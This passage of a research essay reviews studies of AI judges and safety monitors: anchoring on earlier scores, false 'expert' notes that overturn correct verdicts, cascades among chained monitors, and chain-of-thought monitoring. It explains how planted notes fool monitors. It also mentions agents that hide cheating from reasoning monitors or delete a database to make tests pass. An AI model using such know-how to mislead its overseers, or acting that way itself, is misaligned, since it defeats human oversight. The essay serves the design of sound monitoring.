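Kapetanovic and colleagues tried to reduce the effect of earlier scores on GPT-4.1's ratings by making it reason step by step or by warning it to ignore those scores. On the summary, the earlier score lowered the rating by 0.43 with no remedy, by 0.63 with step-by-step reasoning, and by 0.46 with the warning. The warning stopped the rating from depending on how low the earlier score was, but the model still marked the text down.

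The warning worked better on the compliance labels.

| Instruction | Classifier's errors corrected, blind | Same, with wrong label shown | Accuracy on the other 219 cases, blind | Same, with wrong label shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.6% | 11.3% | 76.3% | 68.5% |
| Reason step by step | 36.9% | 22.5% | 68.0% | 62.6% |
| Warning | 29.7% | 22.5% | 74.4% | 74.4% |

With the warning, a wrong label no longer reduced accuracy on the 219 cases, and the model switched only 7 of its 163 correct verdicts to the label shown. On the other 222 cases, the model still made about a quarter fewer corrections when shown the wrong label. Step-by-step reasoning helped the model correct the classifier's errors but made it less accurate on the cases the classifier had got right. With this reasoning, the model still switched 20 of its 149 correct verdicts to the label shown.

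Reasoning may not help much if the judge has already seen the answer it is expected to reach. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, had AI judges compare pairs of summaries, one by a language model and one by older software. They hid the labels showing which was which, showed them correctly, swapped them, or replaced them with official-looking badges that meant nothing. Judges that reasoned through a fixed list of criteria could still write reasons to fit the label. The labels had less influence when the judges had to write notes citing passages from the source, then score from those notes without changing them.

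### Judges that can check for themselves

In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested whether an earlier rating influences judges that can gather their own evidence. The four judges could run code, query databases, inspect files or search the web. They decided whether AI agents had completed tasks from five collections, which included database work, file management and fixing software bugs. Separate automatic checks supplied the right answers.

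Each judge first assessed each case three times without any outside opinion, and the majority counted as its blind verdict. The researchers then added a sentence to its instructions, telling it that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and confidently determined that the agent had met all the requirements, or had left some unmet, whichever contradicted the blind verdict. The judge then assessed the case three more times.

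| Judge | Blind accuracy | Right verdicts made wrong | Wrong verdicts put right | Accuracy with the note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.3% | 38% | 65% | 62.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.7% | 11% | 33% | 75.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 72.1% | 24% | 46% | 67.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 70.5% | 28% | 42% | 62.8% |

Access to the evidence did not stop the note from misleading the judges. Opus was the most accurate of the four when blind and the least accurate with the note. The corruption rate also varied by task, from 3% for Sonnet on software bugs to 77% for Qwen on databases (36 of 47 verdicts). Even a casual remark from someone who admitted they had only skimmed the work overturned 8% of correct verdicts, compared with 26% for the confident expert.

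In about 67% of Sonnet's harmful reversals and 75% of Opus's, the judge investigated much as before and reached the correct conclusion, but then deferred to the expert. In one case, the judge confirmed that an agent had correctly moved all 200 customer records into a database, but failed the work because the expert had "independently verified failure". The percentages are approximate because a panel of three AI models, including Opus itself, sorted the reversals into types. The Claude judges also reversed more often when they investigated for longer, though harder cases may have caused both the longer investigations and the reversals.

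The note's wording made a large difference. In a separate test, Sonnet read a note claiming that a piece of failed work contained every error on a list. Sonnet then marked 80% of the errors it had left unmarked without a note if the note cited a domain expert, and 38% if it cited an earlier AI judge. This result matches the subtitle of *Who Do LLMs Trust? Human Experts Matter More Than Other LLMs* (2026), which also separates a source's authority from its accuracy. Asking Sonnet to check for the errors, instead of asserting that they were there, had about half the effect or less. A developer who wants a second monitor to use the first one's suspicions could therefore pass them on as questions.

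False reports of failure overturned more correct verdicts than false reports of success did in four of the five collections. For a monitor, that would mean more false alarms than misses. The exception was fixing software bugs, the task most like monitoring a coding agent, where false reports of success overturned 36% of correct verdicts and false reports of failure overturned 21%.

The best of four remedies was a one-line instruction telling Sonnet that any earlier review might be unreliable and that it should reach its own conclusion. This cut the corruption rate from 18% to 5%, but also the correction rate from 30% to 12%. For a judge that is right 75% of the time, the instruction would prevent about ten corruptions per 100 cases and lose four or five corrections, so it would be well worth using against notes like these, although Brown and colleagues emphasize the lost corrections. The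 researchers wrote the instruction knowing what kind of note the judge would face, so it may work less well against other kinds. Another remedy, requiring the judge to cite evidence for each point, reduced the corruption rate only to 16%.

### Votes and rejections among people

Earlier ratings similarly influence human judgments outside the laboratory. In *Social Influence Bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) studied a news site where users vote comments up or down. Over five months, they randomly gave some new comments an artificial first vote. The experiment covered 101,281 comments, according to MIT News. Random assignment was needed to separate the effect of the first vote from the quality of the comment.

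An artificial up-vote on a comment made the next viewer 32% more likely to up-vote it and raised its final rating by 25% on average. An artificial down-vote led to more down-votes, but also to up-votes from people who seemed to be correcting it, and the two roughly cancelled out. The researchers followed the same users over time to see whether the first vote changed people's opinions or just changed who voted, and found that changed opinions accounted for at least part of the effect (Taylor, 2013, *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*).

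The up-vote had this effect on stories about politics, business, and culture and society, but not on those about economics, IT or general news. People on this site were more easily swayed towards approval, whereas the AI judges with tools were mostly more easily swayed towards rejection. A developer therefore can't assume that anchoring always pushes monitors in the safer direction.

Expert review is closer to monitoring than voting on comments is. In *Prior and Prejudice*, Stelmakh, Shah and colleagues (2020) asked 133 novice reviewers, mostly graduate students, to assess one machine-learning paper each from a set of 19. Each paper had a short checklist on its first page. For about half the reviewers, chosen at random, the checklist included a statement that NeurIPS, a leading conference, had rejected the paper the year before.

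Reviewers who were told that a paper had been rejected before scored it 0.78 points lower on a 10-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 1.30) than reviewers who weren't told. They also gave lower marks for quality, clarity and significance, so knowing about the rejection seems to have affected how they read the paper as well as their overall score. They were no less confident than the other reviewers. The sample was small, and experienced reviewers may behave differently.

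Stelmakh and colleagues also describe an experiment by Misha Teplitskiy and colleagues, in which medical faculty scored grant applications and then saw invented scores attributed to other reviewers. About 47% changed their scores, and all but one of those changes were towards the scores shown. But grant reviewers are generally expected to reach a consensus, so some may have compromised without changing their minds.

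### When an earlier rating carries real information

A serious objection to all of this is that the earlier ratings in these experiments were random, false or deliberately contrary, whereas a real rating usually carries information. Someone who believes that a competent committee rejected a paper has a good reason to give it a lower rating.

The objection applies even to the AI judges that saw random scores, because they had no reason to think the scores were random. The best average of two equally accurate judges' scores weights them equally. Suppose a judge would give a text 4.2 without seeing another score, and an equally accurate judge had given it 2.0, about the average prior score in the experiment. The best combined estimate would be 3.1, which is 1.1 below the first judge's own score. Claude's scores dropped by only 0.71 on average.

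A judge updating sensibly might move less than that, because the prior score supposedly belonged to an earlier draft, but the size of the shift doesn't prove that the judges were anchoring. There is stronger evidence of anchoring in GPT-4.1's ratings. It responded about equally to prior scores of 1.0 and 3.9 on one text, and it still marked another text down after being explicitly told to ignore the prior score.

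The figures from Brown and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how good an earlier reviewer must be for sharing to help. Their notes always contradicted the judge, so they were right only when the judge was wrong, which was 24% to 30% of the time. Suppose instead that the reviewer is right a share $r$ of the time, independently of the judge. Suppose also that contradictions change the judge's mind at the same rates as in the experiment, and that agreement changes nothing. Sharing then improves accuracy if

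$$r > \frac{\text{right verdicts made wrong}}{\text{right verdicts made wrong} + \text{wrong verdicts put right}},$$

where both are the numbers of verdicts in the experiment. For Opus, these were 287 and 150, so the reviewer would have to be right more than 66% of the time. The threshold is 62% for GPT-OSS, 57% for Qwen and 49% for Sonnet. Shared errors raise it, because the reviewer is then less likely to be right when the judge is wrong. With an error correlation of 0.39, the threshold for Opus would be about 70%. A good reviewer could clear that, so the large corruption rates in the experiment don't show that sharing real verdicts does harm.

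The judges give some sources too much weight, and it isn't clear that they can tell which. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) tested seven models in 324 scenarios with an unreliable partner, where the rules stated how the partner behaved and what each mistake cost. GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at all three stages in 97% of the scenarios. The other models did so in 57% to 82%, and they often paid for checks that couldn't change their decision. The best model can therefore weigh a source almost perfectly when it is told how the source behaves and what mistakes cost, but a monitor that sees only "A blocked this" doesn't have that information.

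Models can also doubt a source and still rely on it. In Pradhan and Goley (2026), *Trust, but Don't Verify*, models read a discussion among four sources and estimated a figure, such as a company's customer retention. One source sometimes gave an impossibly narrow margin of error. Claude Opus 4.5 always spotted this flaw when it reviewed the claim alone, but in the discussion the impossible margin influenced its estimate about as much as a valid one. When its reasoning questioned the margin, the model still endorsed the source 65% of the time.

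Telling the models exactly what to check made some of them trust the source less, even when its statistics were valid. Pradhan and Goley call this blanket scepticism. That term seems a little strong for Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, whose trust fell much further when the statistics were impossible.

A developer can also use an earlier rating without showing it to the next judge. If the ratings are scores, the developer can average them and decide how much weight each one gets, instead of leaving that to the judge. But a judge who never sees the earlier rating isn't prompted to look again. In about a third of the cases where the expert's note corrected a judge, the judge made a decisive check after reading the note that it had skipped when blind. In one case, a blocked web page had kept the judge from verifying an agent's claim about a list of films, and the judge had assumed the claim was true. After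 reading the note, it found an archived copy of the page and saw that the claim was false. Procedures that have judges rate blind first and share information later are meant to keep this benefit.

### Separating updating from anchoring

An experiment could separate justified updating from anchoring by giving judges the same case and earlier score but different information about where the score came from.

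| What the judge knows about the earlier score | Justified updating | Anchoring |
|---|---|---|
| It came from a random number generator | No change | Moves towards the score |
| Its source is usually right, and saw evidence that the judge lacks | Large move | Moves towards the score |
| Its source is only slightly better than chance | Small move | Moves about as far as for a good source |
| Its source is a copy of the judge that read the same log | Little or no move | Moves about as far as for an independent source |

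The experiment should use several high and several low earlier scores, because a judge that updates sensibly would change its rating more for a more extreme score from the same source. The experiment should also include one condition in which the judge sees no earlier score and another in which it sees an irrelevant number in the score's place. Comparing these two conditions would show how much of the shift comes from seeing any number at all.

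Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, offer a way to calculate how far the judge ought to move. They ask a model for its initial probability and for how likely the new evidence would be if the claim were true or false. They then compare the probability it gives after seeing the evidence with the one that follows from its own answers. Suppose monitor B thinks there is a 20% chance that the deletion is harmful, and that A blocks 80% of harmful deletions and 10% of harmless ones. After seeing A block the deletion, B should put the chance of harm at

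$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.8}{0.2 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times 0.1} = 67\%.$$

If B's answer is 90%, B has given A's verdict too much weight. Atwell and colleagues also compare how a model responds to an opinion from the user and to the same opinion from an unnamed third party. This comparison separates the weight the model gives the opinion from its deference to the user.

This method tests only whether B's ratings are consistent with its own estimate of A's reliability, which may be wrong. The experiment should use earlier judges with known error rates, on cases with known answers, and give B those rates in some of the trials. If B updates well only when given the rates, a developer could measure A's error rates and pass them on with A's verdict. If B still moves towards scores it has been told are random, the developer would do better to hide the scores.

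## What happens when judges follow or discuss one another's verdicts

Seeing a score can shift a judge's own rating. When judges work in sequence or talk, each can also pass on what it took from the others, so one piece of evidence may look like several.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose 10% of an agent's actions are harmful, and each monitor flags 80% of the harmful ones and 20% of the harmless ones. Out of 1,000 actions, monitor A flags 80 of the 100 harmful ones and 180 of the 900 harmless ones. An action that A flags therefore has a 31% chance of being harmful (80 out of 260).

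If monitor B judges the same actions independently, it also flags 64 of the 80 harmful actions and 36 of the 180 harmless ones that A flagged, so an action with two flags has a 64% chance of being harmful. If B copies A, the second flag adds no information and the chance stays at 31%. If B copies A half the time and judges independently the other half, the chance is 40%.

Copied approvals are more dangerous, because an overseer who mistakes one for an independent approval will underestimate the chance of harm by a factor of about four. An action that A allows has a 2.7% chance of being harmful. If B independently allows it too, the chance falls to 0.7%, but if B only copies A, it stays at 2.7%.

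A verdict copied from another monitor looks the same in a log as an independent one. Whoever combines the verdicts therefore needs a record of what each monitor had seen when it gave its verdict.

### How a chain of judges stops learning

Judges can end up copying one another even if each one reasons perfectly. In *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change in Informational Cascades*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) call this an informational cascade, which occurs when someone who has watched earlier people act does best to follow them, regardless of their own information.

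The economist Abhijit Banerjee published a similar model in the same year, with an example about two restaurants. A hundred people start out thinking restaurant A is slightly more likely to be better than restaurant B. Then 99 of them get a hint that B is better, and one gets a hint that A is. If that person chooses first, the next person sees them go to A, which cancels their own hint about B, so they fall back on the slight initial preference and choose A. Everyone after them reasons the same way, and all 100 eat at A.

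The same thing can happen to a chain of monitors. Suppose that blocking and allowing are equally likely to be right, and that each monitor's own evidence points to the right verdict 70% of the time. Suppose also that the monitors' errors are independent, and that each monitor sees the earlier verdicts but not the reasons for them.

Monitor A has only its own evidence, so it follows that evidence and is right 70% of the time. Let's say A blocks. If B's evidence also favours blocking, B blocks. If B's evidence favours allowing, it exactly offsets A's verdict, and B flips a coin.

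Monitor C now sees two blocks. A's block multiplies the odds of harm by 7/3. B's block counts for less, because B might have blocked on a coin flip. If the action is harmful, B joins A in blocking with probability 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 85%. If it is harmless, the probability is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 65%. Together the two blocks put the odds of harm at

$$\frac{7}{3} \times \frac{0.85}{0.65} \approx 3.05 \text{ to } 1.$$

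If C's own evidence favours allowing, it divides these odds by 7/3, which leaves 1.3 to 1 in favour of harm. So C blocks regardless of its own evidence. Monitor D can work this out, so it learns nothing from C's verdict and also blocks. Every later monitor does the same.

If A and B disagree, their verdicts cancel, and C starts afresh as if it were first in line. The first two monitors are both right 59.5% of the time and both wrong 19.5% of the time, and they disagree the other 21% of the time. Since each disagreement restarts the process, the chain eventually settles on the right verdict with probability

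$$\frac{0.595}{0.595 + 0.195} \approx 75\%.$$

A chain of nine monitors, or even a thousand, does no better than this. By the jury theorem, a majority of three independent monitors would be right 78% of the time, and a majority of nine would be right 90%.

The chain's record is also misleading. If all nine monitors block, someone who treats the verdicts as independent will estimate the odds of harm at about 2,000 to 1. The real odds are still 3 to 1, because only the first two verdicts carried any information.

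For the same reason, a cascade breaks easily. In this chain, a monitor whose own evidence was right 80% of the time would follow that evidence against any number of earlier verdicts. Bikhchandani and colleagues use this fragility to explain why mass behaviour can change suddenly.

The cascade happens only because each monitor sees the earlier verdicts without the evidence behind them. If the monitors also passed on their evidence, the ninth would have all nine pieces and would be right 90% of the time. A developer can get the same 90% by hiding the monitors' verdicts from one another and taking a vote. Both methods are more accurate than passing on the verdicts alone.

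The loss is much smaller when the monitors tend to make the same errors. With the error correlation of 0.39 that Kohli measured, a majority of nine such monitors would be right about 74% of the time under the beta-binomial model, compared with about 71% for a chain that followed the rules above.

### Pooling evidence that no single judge holds

Discussion lets judges share reasons as well as verdicts. Its main benefit is that a group can combine facts that no single member has in full.

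In the database case, suppose all three monitors can see that the database's name contains "old", that nothing in the project's code refers to it, and that the developer asked for a tidy-up. Only monitor A can see that something wrote to the database this morning, only B can see that a billing job reads from it, and only C can see that the last backup failed. Each monitor has three reasons to allow the deletion and one reason for doubt, so each might well allow it. They would then vote unanimously for the wrong decision. Letting a single objection block the deletion wouldn't help, because no monitor would object. If the monitors pooled their information, they would almost certainly block it.

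In a 1985 experiment by the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus, groups of four students chose the best of three candidates for student president. When every member had read all the information, 83% of the groups chose the candidate with the most good points. Other groups received the same information divided among their members, so that each member saw only some of the best candidate's good points. Only about 18% of these groups chose that candidate, although the members could have pieced together all the information by talking.

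Stasser and Titus concluded that people mostly discuss what everyone already knows, and mostly bring up facts that support the choice they favored beforehand. So discussion lets people pool what they know but doesn't ensure that they will. A developer could try asking each monitor to list the facts it found before any monitor gives a verdict, particularly if the monitors read different records.

### Whether exchange alone raises accuracy

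Monitors that are copies of one model and read the same log have little information that the others lack. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) tested what discussion adds in roughly this situation. Five copies of a small language model answered a question, then read one another's answers and revised their own for two, three or five rounds. A majority vote then determined the final answer. The researchers call this debate, but the copies don't have to take sides and there is no separate judge.

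The models took seven tests, including arithmetic, medicine and common sense. Qwen2.5 7B averaged 72.1% alone and 76.9% when five copies voted without discussion. When the copies discussed first, the vote was right 70.5% to 73.8% of the time, and more rounds of discussion lowered accuracy. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 62.0% alone, 72.4% with a plain vote, and 67.6% to 69.3% with discussion. Having each copy read only some of the others' answers, or having one copy merge all the answers, didn't beat a plain vote on average either.

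In the only one of the seven tests that involved judging, the models had to pick the more helpful or harmless of two responses. Discussion did slightly better than voting, but all the scores were close to the 50% expected from guessing, so the test is weak evidence about monitors in either direction.

Choi and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation. A model's belief works like an urn of coloured balls, with one colour for each possible answer, and the model answers by drawing a ball. After each round, it adds one ball to its urn for every answer it has read, including its own. Let $p$ be the share of balls for the right answer, $S$ the number of balls in the urn, and $n$ the number of answers read. If the models have the same beliefs, the expected number of right answers is $np$, and the expected new share is

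$$\frac{pS + np}{S + n} = p.$$

Suppose each of five models starts with seven balls for the right answer and three for a wrong one. If all five happen to answer correctly, the share of balls for the right answer rises from 70% to 80%. If only one does, the share falls to 53%. Averaged over all possible outcomes, the share stays at 70%, so corrections and corruptions cancel out. Mathematicians call this kind of process a martingale.

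Discussion makes the final vote slightly worse in this urn model. Five models with these urns would reach a correct majority 83.7% of the time before any discussion and 82.6% after one round, because the same answers have swayed them all. If each urn starts with only one ball's worth of belief, split 70–30, the figure after one round drops to 78%.

The result depends on some strong assumptions. The peers a model reads must, on average, be as confident in the right answer as the model is. Identical models that all read one another meet this condition. The model must also give every answer it reads the same weight, however good the supporting reasons are.

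Most replies to Choi and colleagues target the equal weighting. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) proves that discussion raises expected accuracy if the models state how confident they are and tend to be more confident when they are right. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) derives a similar gain for models trained to criticise what they read. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) describes a rival theory by Hu and colleagues, in which one answer that strongly fits the truth can pull the others towards it. In this theory, discussion then beats the initial vote if further conditions hold.

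Some models do seem to give better answers more weight. In *When Debate Helps* (2026), discussion gave Qwen2.5 3B little advantage over voting, whereas the newer Qwen3 4B improved from round to round. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) argues that the theorem doesn't cover open-ended writing, where nobody can count matching answers. Monitors that allow or block an action give answers that can be counted, so this exception doesn't apply to them.

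A lot therefore depends on whether monitors can check what they read. If B writes only "block", A has nothing to check, but if B writes that a billing job used the database last night, A can look for the job in the log. True claims pass this check more often than false ones, which creates the upward drift missing from the urn model.

### The same answer, with and without the discussion in view

A judge may also read a discussion it took no part in. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026) wanted to separate a discussion's effect on an answer from its effect on the judge of that answer.

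The study used 500 questions from each of three tests, TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), MMLU-Pro (many academic subjects) and ARC-Challenge (science). Four small open models answered each question in one to three sentences and then answered it again. Before some of the second answers, the model read the views of six named people, who all gave the right answer, all gave the same wrong answer, or split three to three. The views were bare claims, such as "I think this answer is you will develop arthritis" in response to a question about cracking one's knuckles.

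Judges then rated the truthfulness of each second answer from 1 to 5, once without seeing the six views and once while seeing them. The answer was identical both times, so only the judge's reaction to the views could change the rating. The same four models judged all three tests, and two others, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4-mini, judged only the TruthfulQA answers.

In the table, a positive number means the judge gave higher ratings when it saw six right views and lower ratings when it saw six wrong ones. A negative number means the reverse.

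| Judge | TruthfulQA | MMLU-Pro | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | +0.64 | +0.32 | +0.67 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.01 | +0.26 | +0.46 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.24 | −0.17 | −0.18 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.33 | −0.04 | −0.45 |
| GPT-4o | −0.10 | – | – |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.17 | – | – |

These numbers come from a statistical model and are not points on the rating scale. For Mistral on TruthfulQA, +0.64 means that seeing six right views nearly doubled the odds of a rating at or above any given level, and seeing six wrong views nearly halved them. Gemma went the other way. Its odds of giving a high rating rose by about 39% when everyone in view was wrong. (The sizes for the two GPT models aren't directly comparable with the rest, because the researchers estimated them separately.)

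It isn't clear why the judges reacted in opposite directions. The analysis doesn't record whether each answer agreed with the six views, so a negative number could mean that a judge rewarded answers for resisting a wrong consensus, which would be good in a safety monitor, or for joining one, which would be bad. Either way, a developer can't test one monitor and assume that another will react the same way. An average over several judges could also show almost no effect even if each judge reacted strongly.

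The judges had trouble even without the six views. The four open models agreed only weakly when judging the same answers, scoring 0.235 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When they rated reference answers from the tests, they gave the right ones 3.91 on average and the wrong ones 2.32. When they were shown the correct answer, the averages were 4.90 and 1.60. Judges this unsure of the facts may react more to others' opinions than a stronger monitor would.

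Guerra and colleagues also conclude that wrong peers misled the answering models more than right peers helped them. This finding is about those models, not the judges. On TruthfulQA, the models' average support for a chosen wrong answer was 14.2% with no peers, 9.0% after six right views, and 32.6% after six wrong ones. On the other two tests, right views lowered it by about one point, and wrong views raised it by 18 to 20 points.

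That conclusion depends on the measure used, which counts support for the specific wrong answer that the wrong peers argued for. That answer had little support to begin with, so right peers could not reduce it much. On TruthfulQA, the study also used an automatic truthfulness score, and the two effects were about equal. Right views raised the score from 80% to 91%, and wrong views lowered it to 71%. When answers were scored by similarity to the correct answer, right views helped more than wrong ones hurt on all three tests, though copying the peers' words would also raise that score.

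The models' answers also got slightly worse when the same claims came from named people instead of appearing as plain text. Repeating a claim six times without names made little difference. On TruthfulQA, when six people all gave wrong views, giving one of them a title such as "team leader" raised support for the wrong answer from 25.5% to 39.7%. Developers who pass claims between monitors should probably leave out who made them.

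### Judges that negotiate a score

Song, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested judges that talk directly to each other. Their paper, *Beyond Consensus*, shares its title with the unrelated 2025 study of judges that approve too much. Six models scored, from 1 to 5, 600 Korean essays and 700 summaries of news articles, and the researchers compared these scores with human ones. In the main arrangement, one judge was told to be strict and another to be lenient. Each gave a score, then read the other's score and reasons and revised its own four times. The final score was the average of the two.

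The table gives the typical distance from the human scores, calculated so that large errors count for more.

| Arrangement | Essays | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| One judge told to be strict | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| Two neutral judges in discussion | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| A strict and a lenient judge in discussion | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| The same, with each other's scores hidden | 1.04 | 0.99 |

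One judge working alone came closest to the human scores on both tasks. Discussion moved the scores further from the human ones, mostly because of the strict role. Two neutral judges did almost as well as one on the summaries and somewhat worse on the essays, so discussion by itself did little harm, but it brought no gain to justify the extra work.

The strict judge also had more influence than the lenient one. People gave the essays 3.49 on average, a single judge gave them 3.35, and the strict and lenient pair settled on 2.90. Song and colleagues found that the pair's score was well below the midpoint of the scores the two judges gave when working alone. In safety monitoring, a similar effect would mean more false alarms and fewer misses, which some developers would accept.

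Hiding the scores left the two judges further apart on average and further from the human scores, which is surprising given how strongly a visible score can anchor a judge. This shows that removing scores from a discussion won't necessarily fix it. The judges still read each other's reasons, so the test doesn't show what would happen if they saw nothing at all.

In *Judging with Many Minds*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether discussion makes judges more biased. A judge compared two answers, then heard from a critic instructed to offer a different view. The researchers counted how often the final verdict stayed the same when they swapped the order of the answers, padded one with extra words, or added a claim that most people preferred one, none of which should matter. In a fourth test, they asked the models to reason first, which could reasonably change a verdict.

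After one round with the critic, the verdicts were less stable in all four tests, by about 8 percentage points on average. DeepSeek-V3, one of the strongest models in the study, kept the same verdict when the order was swapped 82% of the time when judging alone and 72% after one round. Further rounds made little difference.

Ma and colleagues conclude that discussion amplifies bias. They may be right, but the stability of verdicts measures bias only indirectly. A critic told to disagree will probably change some verdicts at random, which would also make them less stable. The study therefore shows that verdicts became easier to change, but less clearly that they became more biased.

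Two other arrangements in the same study held up better. In one, several judges worked separately, and another model read all their judgments before picking one or writing its own. Its verdicts were only about 1.4 points less stable than a single judge's. With four judges, they were about as stable, and sometimes more stable when the order of the answers changed. In the other arrangement, the critic was a model altered so that the order of the answers couldn't affect it. Three rounds with this critic raised GPT-4o mini's stability when the answers were swapped from 79% to 83% on one of the two datasets. So discussion can reduce a bias if one of the participants doesn't have it.

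### When influence helps groups of people

Experiments with people have also had mixed results. In *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect* (2011), Jan Lorenz and colleagues asked 144 students in Zurich to estimate facts such as Switzerland's population density, five times in a row. Some students saw nothing from the others, some saw the average of the others' guesses, and some saw every guess. Those who saw other people's guesses gave increasingly similar estimates and became more confident, but the groups didn't become more accurate overall, so their agreement wasn't a reliable sign of accuracy.

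*Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds* (Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola, 2017) found that influence could improve a group's estimate. In the experiment, 1,360 participants made a guess, saw the average guess of the people they were connected to, and revised their own guess twice. When everyone had the same number of connections, the group's average became more accurate. When one person was at the centre and everyone else saw only that person's guess, the group moved towards that guess, whether or not it was accurate.

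In Becker and colleagues' experiment, the average guess improved because the less accurate people tended to revise more. Suppose the true value is 100 and three people guess 90, 110 and 250, for an average of 150. If all three move halfway to the average, their guesses become 120, 130 and 200, and the average is still 150, much as exchange alone changes nothing on average in the urn model. But if the two more accurate people keep their guesses and only the third moves halfway, the average falls to about 133.

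AI judges may lack this useful stubbornness. In Brown and colleagues' experiment, Claude Opus 4.7 was the most accurate judge when blind but also had the highest corruption rate. In a discussion among those four judges, the best one might therefore change its verdict the most. A developer can check for this by measuring each monitor's corruption rate before letting the monitors discuss their verdicts.

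Expert reviewers seem to resist being swayed by whoever speaks first in a discussion. Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues (2020) tested this in *A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions*. They ran the trial at ICML 2020, a leading machine-learning conference where reviewers submit their own reviews before they discuss a paper. It covered 1,544 borderline papers on which the reviewers disagreed, and involved 2,797 reviewers according to the team's conference summary, *Effect of Positive vs Negative Reviewer-Led Discussion on Herding and Acceptance Rates*.

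For about half the papers, chosen at random, the organisers asked the most favourable reviewer to open the discussion and later asked the most critical one to join in. They reversed the order for the rest. The requests affected who opened the discussion. Reviewers who did so had given the paper an average of 4.03 out of 6 in the first group and 2.76 in the second.

The first group had slightly fewer acceptances than the second, 21% against 25%, a difference that could easily be chance. If reviewers had tended to follow the opening opinion, the first group should have had more. The average score per paper hardly changed in either group. The reviewers did move closer to agreement, by about the same amount whoever spoke first.

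This contrasts with older laboratory studies, in which the first proposal predicted a group's decision better than the members' initial opinions did. In some of those studies, though, people chose whether to speak first, so a forceful person might have both spoken first and won the argument. When one of the studies instead picked the first speaker at random, that person had much less influence.

The ICML trial tested only the order of speaking, because all the reviewers could read one another's reviews before anyone posted a message. It didn't test the effect of seeing other verdicts or measure whether the decisions were right, so it doesn't show that discussion is safe. An earlier study of hospital care, which Stelmakh and colleagues describe, gives some reason to doubt that discussion makes decisions more accurate. Pairs of reviewers who discussed a case agreed with each other more afterwards,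 but they agreed no better with other pairs who had discussed the same case. If discussion had led each pair towards the truth, different pairs should also have agreed more.

Writing a review first may have kept the ICML reviewers from being swayed by the opening speaker, since each had already committed to a position. The trial didn't test this explanation, because it had no comparison group that entered the discussion without writing reviews.

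## Letting the monitored model explain itself to the monitor

The monitored model tends to know more about the action it proposes than anyone else, so a monitor could learn a lot from its explanation. But the monitor can't assume the explanation is accurate, because the model's training may have rewarded it for getting such proposals accepted. Another monitor usually has no stake in whether the action goes ahead.

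### What the monitored model can add

Before proposing the deletion, the agent in the database case may have spent an hour reading the project's files and found a note recording that all orders moved to a new server in March. A monitor that sees only the command has to guess whether the deletion is safe, and would probably block it. If the agent pointed to the note, the monitor could read it and avoid a false alarm.

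The agent's words can also reveal a danger. Two agents might issue the same command to delete the same database, one after confirming that it is empty and the other to make a recurring test failure disappear. Their chains of thought would probably differ. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommend reading chains of thought for this kind of intent, but warn that the method will miss some misbehaviour and may be fragile.

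An alarming chain of thought is much stronger evidence than a reassuring one. Suppose one proposed deletion in 100 comes from an agent that knows it is doing wrong. Suppose also that such an agent reveals this in its reasoning 60% of the time, and that an innocent agent writes something equally suspicious 1% of the time. Suspicious reasoning then raises the chance of bad intent from 1% to 38%, while clean reasoning lowers it only to 0.4%. A developer could therefore let monitors treat the chain of thought as grounds for blocking an action but not for allowing one. The note about the new server could still count in the agent's favour, because the monitor can check it.

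### Reasoning and justification

A chain of thought and a justification may contain the same sentences, but a chain of thought helps the model finish its task even if nobody reads it, whereas a justification works only through its effect on a reader.

OpenAI gives two reasons to expect modern reasoning models to be candid in their chains of thought. Training doesn't penalise them for what they write there, whereas older chat models asked to think step by step had to keep their reasoning as polite and harmless as any other reply. Training also favours reasoning that leads to a rewarded answer, so the chain of thought should contain thinking that the model actually uses.

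One of OpenAI's experiments compares the two kinds of text fairly directly. After a model finished a task, the researchers asked it a follow-up question, such as whether it had done anything "sketchy". The model reasoned about the question and then replied. Monitors were better at judging the original behaviour when they could read this new reasoning, and improved less when they saw only the reply. OpenAI concludes that the models were not forthcoming in their replies but revealed more in their reasoning. The researchers tried only a few kinds of question and call the results preliminary.

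The distinction weakens once a model expects someone to read its reasoning. If a developer penalises chains of thought that mention cheating, the model may learn to cheat without mentioning it. OpenAI notes that training could have a milder version of this effect even if nobody grades the reasoning, by steering models away from lines of thought that tend to end in poorly rewarded answers. A model may also learn from its instructions or training data that monitors read chains of thought, and write its own with monitors in mind. Its reasoning would then be partly a justification, though it would still help the model solve the problem.

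### Claims the monitor can check

Economists have studied advice from people with a stake in the outcome since the early 1980s. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most of this work into two groups. In one, the adviser can withhold information but can't lie, because the listener can verify every claim. In the other, the listener can verify nothing and the adviser can lie freely.

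When claims can be checked, a sceptical listener can learn a lot from silence. Suppose the agent has a record that bears on whether the deletion is safe, and the monitor knows the agent has it. Depending on what the record shows, the chance that the deletion is safe is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%, all equally likely. The agent wants the deletion to look as safe as possible. It can show the record or withhold it, but can't forge it.

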